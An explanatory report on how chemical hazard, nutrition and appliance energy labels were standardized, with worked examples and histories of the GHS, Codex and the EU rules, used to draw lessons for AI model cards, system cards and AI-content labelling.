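# What hazard, nutrition and energy labels teach about standardizing AI disclosures

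## What is a standardized label, and what counts as an AI disclosure?

A standardized label is a short notice in a fixed format that people see when they buy or use a product. A public authority usually decides what the label contains, so that buyers and workers can compare products without relying on each maker's own wording. The best-known examples are hazard labels on chemical containers, nutrition panels on packaged food and energy labels on appliances. All of them are disclosures, meaning information that the maker or user of a product must give, or chooses to give, to others.

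Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also make disclosures. They publish documents about their models, and they or their customers mark AI-generated pictures, recordings and text. Governments and researchers have proposed a common format for these disclosures, often based on the food label. Hazard, nutrition and energy labels became only partly comparable across countries because of how they were designed.

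### Three labels and what a reader learns from them

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a set of model rules that a United Nations council endorsed in 2003. Take a drum of liquid that is poisonous to swallow. The manufacturer begins with the acute toxicity estimate, which is roughly the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of a group of test animals. A low number therefore means a strong poison. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training institute, lists the label elements that belong to each range:

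| Estimate (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| over 5, up to 50 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| over 50, up to 300 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| over 300, up to 2,000 | exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| over 2,000, up to 5,000 | none | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

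At an estimate of 200 mg/kg, the drum carries a skull, the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed". A worker learns the kind of harm from the picture, its relative severity from the signal word and the specific harm from the phrase. If a product has several hazards that call for different signal words, its label uses only the stronger one. The drum also carries precautionary statements on how to prevent harm, respond to a spill, store the product and dispose of it, along with a product name or number and the supplier's name, address and telephone number.

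Nutrition panels give amounts instead of warnings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the American panel in *How to Understand and Use the Nutrition Facts Label*, using a frozen lasagna as the example. The top lines give the serving size, one cup, and the number of servings in the package, four. The serving size reflects how much people typically eat and is not a recommendation. Each serving has 280 calories. The panel then lists the weight of each nutrient and, for most, a "% Daily Value", the share of a day's reference amount that one serving supplies. The lasagna has 850 mg of sodium per serving, and the Daily Value for sodium is a limit of 2,300 mg, so the panel shows 37%. The FDA counts 5% or less as low and 20% or more as high. Readers have to work out the totals for the whole package themselves. Someone who eats all of it takes in 1,120 calories and 3,400 mg of sodium,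 almost one and a half times the daily limit.

The European Union's energy label ranks appliances. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019), which covers refrigerators, the label shows a coloured scale from A to G and a black arrow with the appliance's own class. It also gives the yearly electricity use in kilowatt-hours, the volume of the frozen and unfrozen compartments in litres, the noise in decibels with a noise class from A to D, the supplier, the model and a QR code. The class comes from an energy efficiency index:

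index = 100 × (annual consumption ÷ standard annual consumption)

Testers measure a fridge's daily consumption in a room at 16 °C and again at 32 °C, then average the two and scale the result up to a year. The standard consumption is a reference figure calculated from the appliance's volumes, compartment types and features. Suppose a fridge uses 0.4 kWh a day in the cooler room and 0.8 kWh in the warmer one. The average is 0.6 kWh a day, or 219 kWh a year. If its standard consumption is 300 kWh, it uses 73% of the standard, so its index is 73. That puts it in class D, which covers values above 64 and up to 80.

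Now suppose a bigger model uses 270 kWh against a standard of 450. Its index is 60, which puts it in class C. The bigger fridge has the better letter but the higher electricity bill, and SEAI, Ireland's energy agency, warns buyers that this can happen. The letter compares a fridge with others of its own size and type, while the kilowatt-hour figure can be compared across all fridges. A buyer who looks only at the letter can therefore misjudge the electricity cost.

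### The four elements of a label system

Each of these labels depends on four elements that somebody had to define: a test method, thresholds or reference values, a format, and a legal duty with checks.

The test method specifies how to measure the number on a label. For refrigerators, the European Commission prescribes two room temperatures and target temperatures of 4 °C in the fresh-food compartment and −18 °C in the freezer. Small heaters that prevent condensation must run at maximum during the test if the user can switch them on and off. Without such detailed rules, two laboratories could report different figures for the same machine. The American rules for food are looser. The FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) recommends the official methods of AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists, but leaves the choice of data to the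 manufacturer, who is responsible for the figures.

A laboratory number means little to a shopper without something to compare it with. Thresholds sort numbers into classes, as the line at 300 mg/kg separates "Danger" from "Warning". Reference values put numbers on a scale, as the 2,300 mg daily value for sodium does. Both are conventions, so a substance at 300 mg/kg carries a different picture from one at 301, though it is hardly more poisonous. Sometimes there is no agreed reference. The lasagna panel lists 6 g of total sugars without a percentage because no one has recommended a daily total, so readers have to judge the amount for themselves.

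Format covers the look and wording of the notice. The EU regulation has the most detailed rules, requiring a label at least 96 mm wide and 192 mm high, a pure white background, one of two permitted typefaces and a specified ink mix for every arrow on the scale. The GHS fixes the pictograms, signal words and hazard statements, which should appear together, but leaves the layout to national authorities or the supplier.

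The fourth element is a law that requires someone to show the label and an authority that can check whether it is accurate. The FDA combines one package from each of twelve randomly chosen shipping cases into a single sample and compares the laboratory result with the nutrition panel. For calories, fat and sodium, the result may exceed the printed figure by up to 20 percent, so the lasagna could contain 1,020 mg of sodium per serving and still comply. National authorities in the EU may buy and test a single refrigerator, and they accept yearly energy consumption up to 10 percent above the declared figure before testing more units.

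Countries can agree on one of these elements and differ on the rest. The GHS, for example, harmonizes a great deal but leaves gaps in every column. It is voluntary, so the legal duty comes from national law such as OSHA's *Appendix C to §1910.1200*, in which the US workplace safety regulator orders that each label "shall include" the GHS elements. Regulators also adopt only the parts within their powers. Minnesota's workplace rules require eight of the nine GHS pictograms, according to Bemidji State University's *Global Harmonized System (GHS) Labels*; the ninth covers environmental hazards, which the workplace regulator has no power over.

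The GHS only partly harmonizes test methods. It refers to specific tests for physical hazards such as flammability, but for health hazards it accepts any scientifically sound method and never requires a company to generate new data. Two manufacturers who start from different studies can therefore label the same substance differently without breaking the rules.

A shared format can also hide different thresholds. If a second country copied the EU's coloured scale but ended class D at an index of 70, the fridge with an index of 73 would be a D in the EU and an E in the second country, on labels with the same design. This is arguably worse for a traveller or an importer than two labels that look different, because nothing on the label shows that the thresholds differ.

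### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the harm a thing can do. Risk also depends on how likely exposure and harm are. A strong acid is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and in an open bucket, but the bucket poses more risk. According to a UNITAR leaflet on chemicals, risk comes from a substance's hazardous properties combined with how people produce, use and dispose of it.

GHS classification is based on intrinsic hazard because a manufacturer knows the substance but not the ventilation, gloves or habits in every workshop that buys it. A hazard label can stay the same from factory to customer, but it can alarm people whose exposure is slight. The United Nations (2017) makes one exception, allowing an authority to base a consumer product's label on the likelihood of injury, but only for chronic effects such as cancer. Consumer labels for acute poisoning, fire and environmental damage are still based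 on hazard.

Food and energy labels also depend on an assumption about use. The sodium figure holds for one cup of lasagna, and the fridge's yearly consumption holds for the two test temperatures. Users have to adjust these figures for their own circumstances, so the label helps only if its assumption is visible. That is why the FDA tells readers to look at the serving size first.

### Short labels and long documents

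Chemical suppliers write a label for whoever handles the container and a safety data sheet for readers who need more detail. The sheet is a long technical document with sixteen fixed headings, including first aid, firefighting, exposure controls, toxicology and transport. Employers use it to plan training and protection, and emergency responders and poison centres also use it. According to UNITAR's guide, the sheet describes the product and usually cannot cover the conditions of a particular workplace.

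The EU similarly pairs a short label with a fuller record for appliances. The QR code on the energy label leads to a public register with more data on each model. National authorities use the register to verify the labels, according to the European Commission's *Why should I scan the QR code on the energy label?* American food labels have no public counterpart to this register. Companies calculate their nutrition panels from private databases that outsiders seldom see, so shoppers have only the short label and rely on the FDA's spot checks to verify it.

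### The AI disclosures at issue

Two kinds of AI disclosure have developed separately, one about models and the other about the content that people make with them.

A model card is a structured document that describes one AI model's intended uses, test results, data and limits. A system card covers a whole deployed system, which may combine several models with other software, and usually reports safety tests and safeguards. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), groups both with datasheets, which describe the data behind a model. OpenAI told the NTIA that a system's effects depend on the model and also on its use, its context, and safeguards such as access controls and monitoring for abuse. In chemical labeling terms, a model card mostly describes hazard, while a system card comes closer to describing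 risk.

Opinions differ on who reads these cards. Writing to NTIA, Google DeepMind named developers, users and regulators, while the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had experts and trained members of the community in mind. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, valued the long cards but thought they failed users and people affected by AI systems. This suggests that the cards are closer to a safety data sheet than to the label on a chemical drum. NTIA suggested several levels of detail for different audiences, with a short "nutritional label" for the general public.

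Content marking comes in two forms. A content label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption stating that AI made a video. Machine-readable marking is information for software, either metadata attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the image, sound or text. Ordinary viewers will not notice it, but online platforms, newsrooms and fact-checkers can use it if they have the right detection tool.

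EU law distinguishes between the provider, who supplies an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) summarizes the duties that apply under the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. Deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and AI-made text published on matters of public interest must be clearly labelled. People must also be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to demonstrate compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

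Unlike all the older labels, a content label describes origin and isn't based on a measured quantity. A viewer can't tell from a "made with AI" label whether a picture is misleading, and can't assume that an unlabeled picture is genuine.

Designers of AI disclosures have borrowed the look of the food label for years. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) presented a prototype for data specialists who choose training data. Its seven modules covered such things as the source of the data, simple statistics and correlations with outside data. Only the module with basic facts (file name, size, licence, share of missing entries) was compulsory. The team deliberately prescribed no single approach and did not assign any particular group to produce the labels. This made the prototype flexible, but it lacked most of the rules behind a food label.

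Two of the four elements already exist for AI, at least in part. The EU has a legal duty for some content, and there is the beginning of a format, since many developers take the headings of their model cards from the same paper by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. A test method for models would be an examination that gives the same result for the same model when two companies run it in the same way. For content, it would be a reliable way to tell whether AI made a given picture. The thresholds would have to specify what test score makes a model dangerous, and how much editing with AI turns a photograph into AI-generated content.

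## How did chemical hazard labels become one international system?

Many countries required hazard labels on chemicals long before they agreed on thresholds, and AI disclosures now have the same gap. OSHA and the United Nations have both illustrated the problem with the same substance, which has an oral lethal dose of about 257 mg per kilogram of body weight. Before the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), it was classified as "toxic" in some countries, "harmful" in others and not hazardous in the rest.

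Regulators could accept the same laboratory result and still classify a chemical differently, because they used different cutoffs. American workplace rules classified a substance as toxic if its lethal dose was between 50 and 500 mg/kg. European rules used "toxic" for doses between 25 and 200 mg/kg and "harmful" for doses from 200 to 2,000. A manufacturer that shipped the same chemical to Chicago and Rotterdam had to classify it twice and print two labels, and a worker who handled drums from both places could see two different words for the same degree of danger.

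### From the Rio summit to the first edition

The first step came in 1990, when members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted Convention 170, a treaty on safety in the use of chemicals at work. Countries that ratify it must have a system for classifying chemicals and must require labels and data sheets. Each country can design its own system, so the treaty could spread hazard labels without making them consistent. The ILO also studied existing systems to find out how much work a common one would take. The main existing systems were the American rules, the Canadian rules, the EU's directives and the UN's recommendations on transporting dangerous goods.

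Governments took up the idea at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, and its action plan, Agenda 21, set 2000 as the target year for a harmonized system, if feasible. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the criteria for health and environmental hazards. The UN's transport experts and the ILO worked on physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and the ILO took charge of labels and data sheets. The transport experts already had an international test manual, which probably explains why the GHS refers to specific tests only for physical hazards.

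Negotiators worked under a rule that harmonization should not reduce the protection of workers, consumers, the public or the environment, but they could not apply it to every substance. The old boundary between "toxic" and "harmful" was 200 mg/kg in Europe and 500 in the United States, and the GHS set it at 300. The substance at 257 therefore moved up from harmful to toxic in Europe, while a substance at 400 moved down from toxic to harmful in the United States. Negotiators could have avoided every such downgrade only by adopting the strictest boundary in use for each hazard, which would have forced the largest changes on everyone else.

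They finished the work in 2001, a year after the target. The UN Economic and Social Council had already widened the remit of its committee on the transport of dangerous goods and, in 1999, created a sub-committee of experts for the GHS. The sub-committee adopted the first edition in December 2002, and the UN published it in 2003. Governments nominate the sub-committee's members, mostly civil servants, who revise the text every two years. At the World Summit on Sustainable Development in 2002, governments urged countries to have the system fully in operation by 2008.

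### From a test result to a label

A supplier classifying a chemical first decides which hazard classes, or kinds of harm, apply, such as acute toxicity, flammability or cancer. Within each class, the supplier then picks a category for severity, with 1 as the most severe. The five dose ranges for acute poisoning by mouth are Categories 1 to 5.

The substance at 257 mg/kg belongs in Category 3, which determines the main elements of its label, including the words "Toxic if swallowed". That statement has a code, H301, that is the same in every language, so a translator looks up the official wording instead of writing a new one. The supplier uses judgment only in the earlier steps, when choosing the data and the category.

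Skin contact and inhalation have their own limits. Suppose the same substance has a lethal dose of 1,500 mg/kg through the skin. That puts it in Category 4 for skin contact, which on its own would require an exclamation mark, the word "Warning" and the statement "Harmful in contact with skin". The combined label shows only the skull and the stronger signal word, but it keeps both hazard statements, so readers can still learn about the lesser hazard from the text.

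Most products are mixtures, and nobody wants to test every dilution on animals. The GHS therefore includes a formula for estimating a mixture's toxicity from that of its ingredients:

100 ÷ mixture's estimate = sum of (each ingredient's percentage ÷ that ingredient's estimate)

Water counts as non-toxic and drops out of the sum. If the supplier dissolves the substance in water until it makes up half of the product, the calculation is 100 ÷ (50 ÷ 257), which gives 514 mg/kg. Weaker solutions move further down the scale:

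| Share of the substance in water | Estimate (mg/kg) | Category | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 257 | 3 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 50% | 514 | 4 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 10% | 2,570 | 5 | May be harmful if swallowed |
| 5% | 5,140 | none | none |

Every row depends on the figure for the pure substance. A supplier who relied on a study that found 320 mg/kg instead of 257 would put even the undiluted product in Category 4.

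### The building block approach

No government had to accept the whole system. Under the building block approach, an authority can choose which hazard classes to adopt, and within a class it can leave out categories, usually the mildest. The parts it adopts should keep the GHS criteria and label elements. This suits regulators with different responsibilities. Transport authorities, for example, care about spills and fires, so they have little use for a category of mild poisons or a warning about cancer after years of exposure.

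The approach also produces different labels from identical data. For example, a cleaning fluid might have a flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire) of 75 °C. The GHS puts liquids with a flash point above 60 °C and up to 93 °C in Category 4 for flammability, with the word "Warning" and the statement "Combustible liquid". OSHA adopted that category, so a drum of the fluid carries the warning in an American factory. The EU left it out, so the same drum needs no flammability warning in a German factory.

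The weak poison in the table is a similar case. Neither the EU nor OSHA uses Category 5 for acute toxicity, so the 10% solution needs no poison warning in the EU or in American workplaces. In a country that uses the category, the label must include the words "May be harmful if swallowed".

A missing hazard statement is hard to interpret because the product may be harmless or the country may not cover that hazard. Statements that do appear are more reliable, as long as countries keep the same limits.

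Some classification limits differ between jurisdictions, mostly those for mixtures. OSHA classifies a mixture as hazardous if it contains at least 0.1% of a suspected carcinogen, although the warning on the label is optional below 1%. In the EU, classification starts at 1%, so a product containing 0.5% would be classified under OSHA's rule but not the EU's. UNITAR's *GHS Implementation Experiences and lessons learned* (2021) includes such limits among the matters that each government has to settle when it writes its own law.

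### How many countries have adopted the system

Most countries missed the 2008 target. By 1 April 2017, 50 countries, or 26% of UN members, had written the system into law for all sectors. Another 15 had done so in part, and 128 not at all. The 28 countries then in the EU made up more than half of the 50. In Africa only Zambia and Mauritius had fully adopted the system, and in Latin America only Ecuador. These figures count legislation, so they do not show whether the laws were enforced.

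Thirteen of the 15 partial adopters, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil, applied the GHS to industrial workplaces but not to consumer products or farming. The GHS therefore doesn't cover drain cleaner sold in an American supermarket, while the same product in a German shop carries GHS pictograms.

Effective government was the factor most closely associated with adoption. Trade openness and a commitment to workplace safety were also associated with it, while national wealth added little once the other factors were accounted for. Ratifying treaties on chemicals and waste was a poor predictor of adoption. Many governments ratified them and still had no GHS law, perhaps because ratification costs less than training classifiers and inspectors. In Barbados, for example, the government approved a detailed GHS strategy in 2013, but political delays and a shortage of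 staff and money held up most of the planned work.

Some countries with weaker institutions adopted the system anyway, and most had outside incentives or support. Albania, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina were aligning their laws with the EU's. Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic planned joint legislation through the Eurasian Economic Union, and Mexico matched its workplace rules to those of its North American trading partners. Zambia had no such bloc to join, but donors had supported its chemicals work for more than a decade. Trade blocs seem to have encouraged adoption more than the UN's target did, since a country that wants to sell to its neighbours has a reason to copy their labels.

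More recent counts are less reliable. GHS Pictograms, a reference site without named authors, lists more than 80 full and partial adopters, compared with 65 in 2017. If the newer figure is right, roughly 110 countries still have no GHS law. Governments have meanwhile set a later deadline of 2030. Under InforMEA's *Target B6*, all of them should implement the system by then "as appropriate for their national circumstances", which lets each government decide how much is appropriate. Delegates in Geneva have since agreed on ways to measure progress towards such goals, according to *Global chemicals conference adopts measures to track progress, accelerate action on chemicals*.

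### Why labels still differ among adopters

UNITAR gathered views from regulators, companies, unions and UN agencies and found six technical causes of divergence. Countries use different editions of the GHS, choose different building blocks, follow different timetables and treat confidential business information differently. Classifiers who apply the same criteria reach different results, and suppliers issue data sheets that are incomplete or contradict one another.

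Countries use different editions because the UN revises the system faster than they change their laws. GHS Pictograms estimates that a country usually needs two to five years to change its law, and a government that takes five years to adopt a new edition will be two editions behind when it finishes. The UN published the eleventh revision in September 2025, but GHS Pictograms names the seventh, from 2017, as the most widely used in early 2026. Even the rule that OSHA issued in 2024 mainly follows the seventh.

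The EU is trying to catch up with the UN text by adopting several revisions at once. *EU CLP Update* (Moseley, 2026) reports that the European Commission notified trading partners in August 2026 that it planned to bring revisions 8 to 11 into EU law, with adoption proposed for the last quarter of the year. The changes include criteria for chemicals under pressure, more use of tests without animals and simpler precautionary statements. They also cover substances that harm the atmosphere, an area where UN experts had only recently added criteria for substances that contribute to global warming (United Nations, 2025). OSHA does not regulate environmental hazards, so the EU's move will widen the gap between European and American labels even as it brings the EU closer to the UN text.

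Timetables also cause differences within a single country. Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026), a trade magazine article about some 4 million data sheets, reports that only about one in five sheets in American workplace libraries was issued after the 2024 rule. Suppliers of mixtures have until 2027 to comply, so many of the older sheets are still legal, and for now workers may find old and new versions in the same library.

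Conflicting classifications are harder to fix, because the GHS has no official list of classified chemicals. The EU has a binding list of "harmonized classifications" for certain substances, and suppliers must use the listed class even if their own studies point to a milder one. Outside the EU, and for substances not on its list, companies mostly do their own classification. UNITAR suggested compiling all the existing national and industry lists and explaining why they differ. A single worldwide list would do more to resolve the conflicts, but governments would have to agree on the evidence for each substance as well as on the criteria.

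Because confidentiality rules vary by country, a company may be able to withhold a component's name in one country but have to disclose it in another. Two data sheets for the same product can therefore differ even when they list the same hazards.

### The EU moves ahead of the UN, then slows down

Countries also add hazards that the UN system lacks. The United States has a class for combustible dust that is older than the GHS. In 2023 the EU added classes for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and for substances that persist in the environment and move easily through water. GHS Pictograms notes that neither has an equivalent in the UN text. European labels can therefore carry warnings that exporters in Asia or America have no reason to print at home. The EU gained protection without waiting for a worldwide agreement, but it also created a new difference between its labels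 and everyone else's.

In 2024 the EU revised its regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals (CLP) to set compulsory formatting rules for printed labels. Until then the law had relied mainly on a general duty to make labels easy to read. The revision also covered online sales, refill stations and digital labels. Some of the new provisions were due to start on 1 July 2026 and others on 1 January 2027 (Vimal, 2025, *EU postpones chemical labelling rules until 2028 to ease business burden*).

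Companies objected to the cost, and in July 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify chemicals law. The European Parliament approved the delay by 441 votes to 108, with 11 abstentions, according to its *Classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals*. The delay moved most of the revised rules to 1 January 2028. The Commission estimated that the whole package, which also covers cosmetics and fertilizers, would save industry at least €363 million a year.

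Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states then rewrote some of the rules themselves in June 2026. They kept a minimum type size for products sold to the general public. According to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*, the deal requires a lowercase x to be at least 1.2 mm high, or 0.9 mm on packages of up to 125 ml. For sales between businesses, they dropped the fixed sizes and kept only the general criteria that the text stand out from its background and be easy to read.

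The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasons. Consumers normally have only the label, while professional users generally know more about the hazards and receive data sheets through the supply chain. That distinction is fair in ordinary work. But the negotiators also conceded that even a trained user may have only the label at hand, and that it must be readable in an accident. A worker facing a leaking drum has little time to look up a data sheet, so there is still a case for a fixed size on labels for professional users.

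Inspectors will also find a general criterion harder to enforce, because they can measure the size of letters but have to argue about whether a label is "easy to read". The negotiators encouraged the European Chemicals Agency to publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable labels, which may reduce disputes.

Other parts of the deal also lower costs by making some warnings slower to appear or less direct. A supplier that learns a product is more hazardous than its label indicates must update the label without undue delay and within 15 months, up from six in the 2024 revision. Small suppliers that buy in their printing and makers of fold-out labels had asked for more time, but shoppers could go on buying a product with an outdated warning for more than a year. For some containers of 10 ml or less, such as ink cartridges, suppliers may move everything except the pictograms to a digital label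 if the outer packaging carries the full printed version. Advertisements to the public need only a standard sentence telling people to read the label, together with the pictograms or the signal word. The 2024 rules would have required the hazard statements as well.

EU ministers approved the regulation in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026), it also postpones the revised CLP rules again, from 2028 to 1 January 2030, more than five years after the EU adopted them.

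## Why do nutrition panels agree across countries while front-of-pack labels do not?

Packaged food carries two kinds of nutrition label, and countries have largely agreed on only one. The panel on the back looks much the same in Chicago, Rotterdam and Mexico City, with figures for energy, fat, carbohydrate, protein, and salt or sodium. The front of the same package may show a letter, a set of coloured lights, a row of stars or a black octagon, depending on the country. The panel gives quantities, so governments could standardize it without agreeing on what people should eat. A front-of-pack label turns those quantities into a judgment about the food, which governments disagree on.

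### From a voluntary panel to a compulsory one

In the 1950s and 1960s the FDA resisted nutrition labels as "quackery" or a matter for doctors, the historian Xaq Frohlich wrote in Time. Growing medical interest in diet changed officials' minds, and in 1973 the agency introduced a "Nutrition Information" panel. The panel was voluntary unless a company advertised a nutrient or a health benefit, in which case the FDA wanted the figures to balance the advertising. Frohlich thinks the panel may have done more harm than good, because it cleared the way for dubious health claims.

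In 1989 the US health secretary admitted that consumers had to be "linguists, scientists, and mind readers" to follow many food labels. A year later Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which ordered the FDA to design one label for all packaged foods. The agency spent three years on consumer research and talks with industry and health groups. It also hired a firm led by the graphic designer Burkey Belser, who gave the panel its bold title, "Nutrition Facts", and the black line around it. Belser meant the line to mark off public property that manufacturers could not touch.

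The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, writes international food standards. Its *Codex Guidelines on Nutrition Labelling* (1985) advised governments to make a nutrition panel compulsory when a company makes a nutrition claim and voluntary otherwise, the same condition as in the American rules of 1973. The core list had only four items: energy, protein, carbohydrate and fat.

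In 2011 Codex added saturated fat, total sugars and sodium to its list of items to declare, bringing the total to seven. In 2012 it made the panel the norm for all prepackaged food, except where a country's circumstances would not support one. EU Regulation 1169/2011 made a panel with the same seven items compulsory on most packaged food from December 2016, though it lists salt instead of sodium. The American panel has all seven, plus others such as fibre, added sugars and calcium.

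### One lasagna on two panels

Agreement on the list still leaves several choices open, as the frozen lasagna from the FDA's guide illustrates. One serving weighs 227 g. The figures below compare the American panel with the one that an EU supplier would have to print:

| | US panel, per serving | EU panel, per 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 280 calories | about 500 kJ / 120 kcal |
| Fat | 9 g (12% of Daily Value) | 4.0 g |
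| Saturated fat | 4.5 g (23%) | 2.0 g |
| Carbohydrate | 34 g (12%) | 13 g |
| Sugars | 6 g | 2.6 g |
| Protein | 15 g | 6.6 g |
| Sodium or salt | 850 mg sodium (37%) | 0.94 g salt |

Most of the differences between countries' nutrition panels can be resolved with arithmetic. Dividing the values for a 227 g serving by 2.27 gives the values per 100 g, and multiplying sodium by 2.5 gives salt. Carbohydrate also requires subtracting fibre from the US figure, because US labels include fibre in total carbohydrate and European labels don't.

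Percentages are harder to compare because their reference values differ between countries. The serving contains 320 mg of calcium. The American Daily Value is 1,300 mg, so the panel shows 25%. The EU uses 800 mg, the figure Codex listed in 1993, so a European supplier who gave the calcium per portion would print 40%.

Rounding can hide a nutrient. Suppose a cooking spray is pure oil and its serving is a quarter of a gram. American rules round fat below half a gram per serving down to zero, so the American panel shows 0 g. The EU panel for the same can shows 100 g of fat per 100 g.

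Codex guidelines recommend nutrition figures per 100 g, although countries where companies normally state serving sizes may use figures per serving alone. This made the guidelines easy to adopt, but an exporter selling under both rules still has to print two panels.

### What a voluntary text is worth in a trade dispute

Codex guidelines are not binding, but a government that departs from them may have to defend itself at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers compulsory product rules, including labels. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for these rules, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. Under Article 2.5, a health rule that follows an international standard "shall be rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle"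 to trade (*Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*), so a country that challenges the rule has to overcome that presumption.

In *European Communities* (2002), Peru relied on a Codex standard to win a WTO dispute over sardines. European law reserved the name for a single species, but the Codex standard allowed sellers to market the species Peru exported as a kind of sardine. The Appellate Body also accepted that a standard can count under Article 2.4 even if the members did not adopt it by consensus, according to InforMEA, so a government can lose a case over a standard it opposed.

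The Codex Secretary told delegates in 2021 that it makes no difference at the WTO whether Codex issues a standard or a guideline, because both are recommendations to governments and their content is what matters.

These rules give a government with no panel of its own a good reason to copy the Codex one. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* describes the Codex rules for ingredient lists and nutrient panels as compulsory and widely adopted. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations similarly followed the Codex standard for food labels in general. Its trade agreement requires members to be guided by international standards in their food safety rules (ASEAN, 2023). But trade law can't explain everything, since the FDA finished its panel before the WTO opened in 1995 and kept the serving as its base.

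### The same lasagna on the front of the pack

Frohlich traces the trouble with front-of-pack labels to the years after 1993, when the FDA's publicity campaign for the nutrition panel ended. Manufacturers and retailers began printing selected nutrient facts on the front, often out of context, to make foods look healthier. Governments responded with labeling schemes of their own.

France introduced Nutri-Score in 2017, and several other European countries, including Germany and Spain, have since recommended it to companies. The score is calculated per 100 g of food. Energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt add points, while protein, fibre, and fruit, vegetables and pulses subtract them. For most solid foods, a total of 0 or less earns an A, 1 to 2 a B, 3 to 10 a C, 11 to 18 a D, and anything higher an E. The lasagna gets one point for energy, one for saturated fat and four for salt, and loses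 two for protein. Its total of 4 earns a C, assuming vegetables make up no more than 40% of it.

The countries that use Nutri-Score brought in this formula from 2024. Under the old one, protein and fibre took away five points, so the same lasagna got a B.

British traffic lights rate fat, saturated fat, sugars and salt separately as green, amber or red. Chile and Mexico require a black octagon for each nutrient above a limit. The FDA has proposed a box with the words "Low", "Med" and "High". Applied to the lasagna, these schemes give quite different results:

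| Scheme | Basis | Result for the lasagna |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | one score per 100 g | C |
| UK traffic lights | each nutrient per 100 g, with a further limit per portion | fat and saturated fat amber, sugars green, salt red |
| Chile's octagons | each nutrient per 100 g | no octagon |
| Mexico's octagons | mainly each nutrient relative to calories | excess saturated fat, excess sodium |
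| FDA's proposed box | share of Daily Value per serving | saturated fat and sodium high, added sugars low |

The lasagna's salt light would be amber based on its 0.94 g of salt per 100 g, but it is red because a 227 g portion contains 2.1 g, above the British limit of 1.8 g per portion.

Chile and Mexico use the same shape for their warning labels but set different thresholds. Chile's sodium limit is 400 mg per 100 g, and the lasagna has 374. Mexico allows less than 1 mg per calorie, and the lasagna has 3, so it carries a sodium warning only in Mexico. A shopper who moves from Santiago to Mexico City could easily conclude that the Chilean lasagna is healthier.

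Each design suits a different reader. Nutri-Score works for someone who is comparing two similar products and accepts its formula's trade-off between nutrients such as salt and protein. Australia's Health Star Rating, which runs from half a star to five, also combines good and bad nutrients in one mark. Traffic lights are better for a person with high blood pressure because they show salt separately, but that person must then decide whether a red for salt outweighs a green for sugars. The octagons suit a hurried shopper who only needs a reason to put something back on the shelf, but they don't help anyone choose between two products that carry none.

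Italy's NutrInform Battery takes the most effort to use because readers have to think about a whole day's meals. According to *Beyond Nutri-Score* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026), it shows energy, fats, saturated fats, sugars and salt per serving, each as a share of the recommended daily intake, without colours or an overall rating. The Nordic Keyhole is the simplest label, a symbol that marks healthier choices.

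### Codex sets principles without choosing a design

*Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* attributes the variety in front-of-pack labels partly to evidence that was still emerging when countries chose them, and partly to cultural and political differences. The variety became permanent because of when Codex acted. It wrote its guidelines for nutrition panels when few countries required a panel. By the time it turned to front-of-pack labels, Britain, Australia, Chile, France and Mexico all had schemes they wanted to keep.

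According to the minutes of the Codex Committee on Food Labelling (2021), New Zealand, which led the drafting, reminded delegates that the guidelines on front-of-pack labels had to be flexible enough for every existing and future system. The committee agreed that national law could make the labels voluntary or compulsory. It also deleted a clause that might have excluded some existing schemes because they also count as nutrition claims. Under the remaining principles, a label should be consistent with the nutrition panel, follow national or regional dietary guidance and be visible at the point of purchase. Governments should also educate consumers about the label and evaluate its effects.

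The sharpest dispute was over the EU's proposed principle that labels should be "objective and non-discriminatory", which was meant to stop a formula from penalizing a food without a sound scientific reason. The World Health Organization's representative objected that discrimination between foods is the purpose of such a label. The committee left the principle out, and the EU recorded a reservation. Russia opposed compulsory labels and wanted exemptions for single-ingredient foods such as butter, cheese and sugar.

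The Codex Commission adopted the guidelines that November. Governments can now cite them in a trade dispute to defend almost any label design, but have no reason to replace their own design with a neighbour's.

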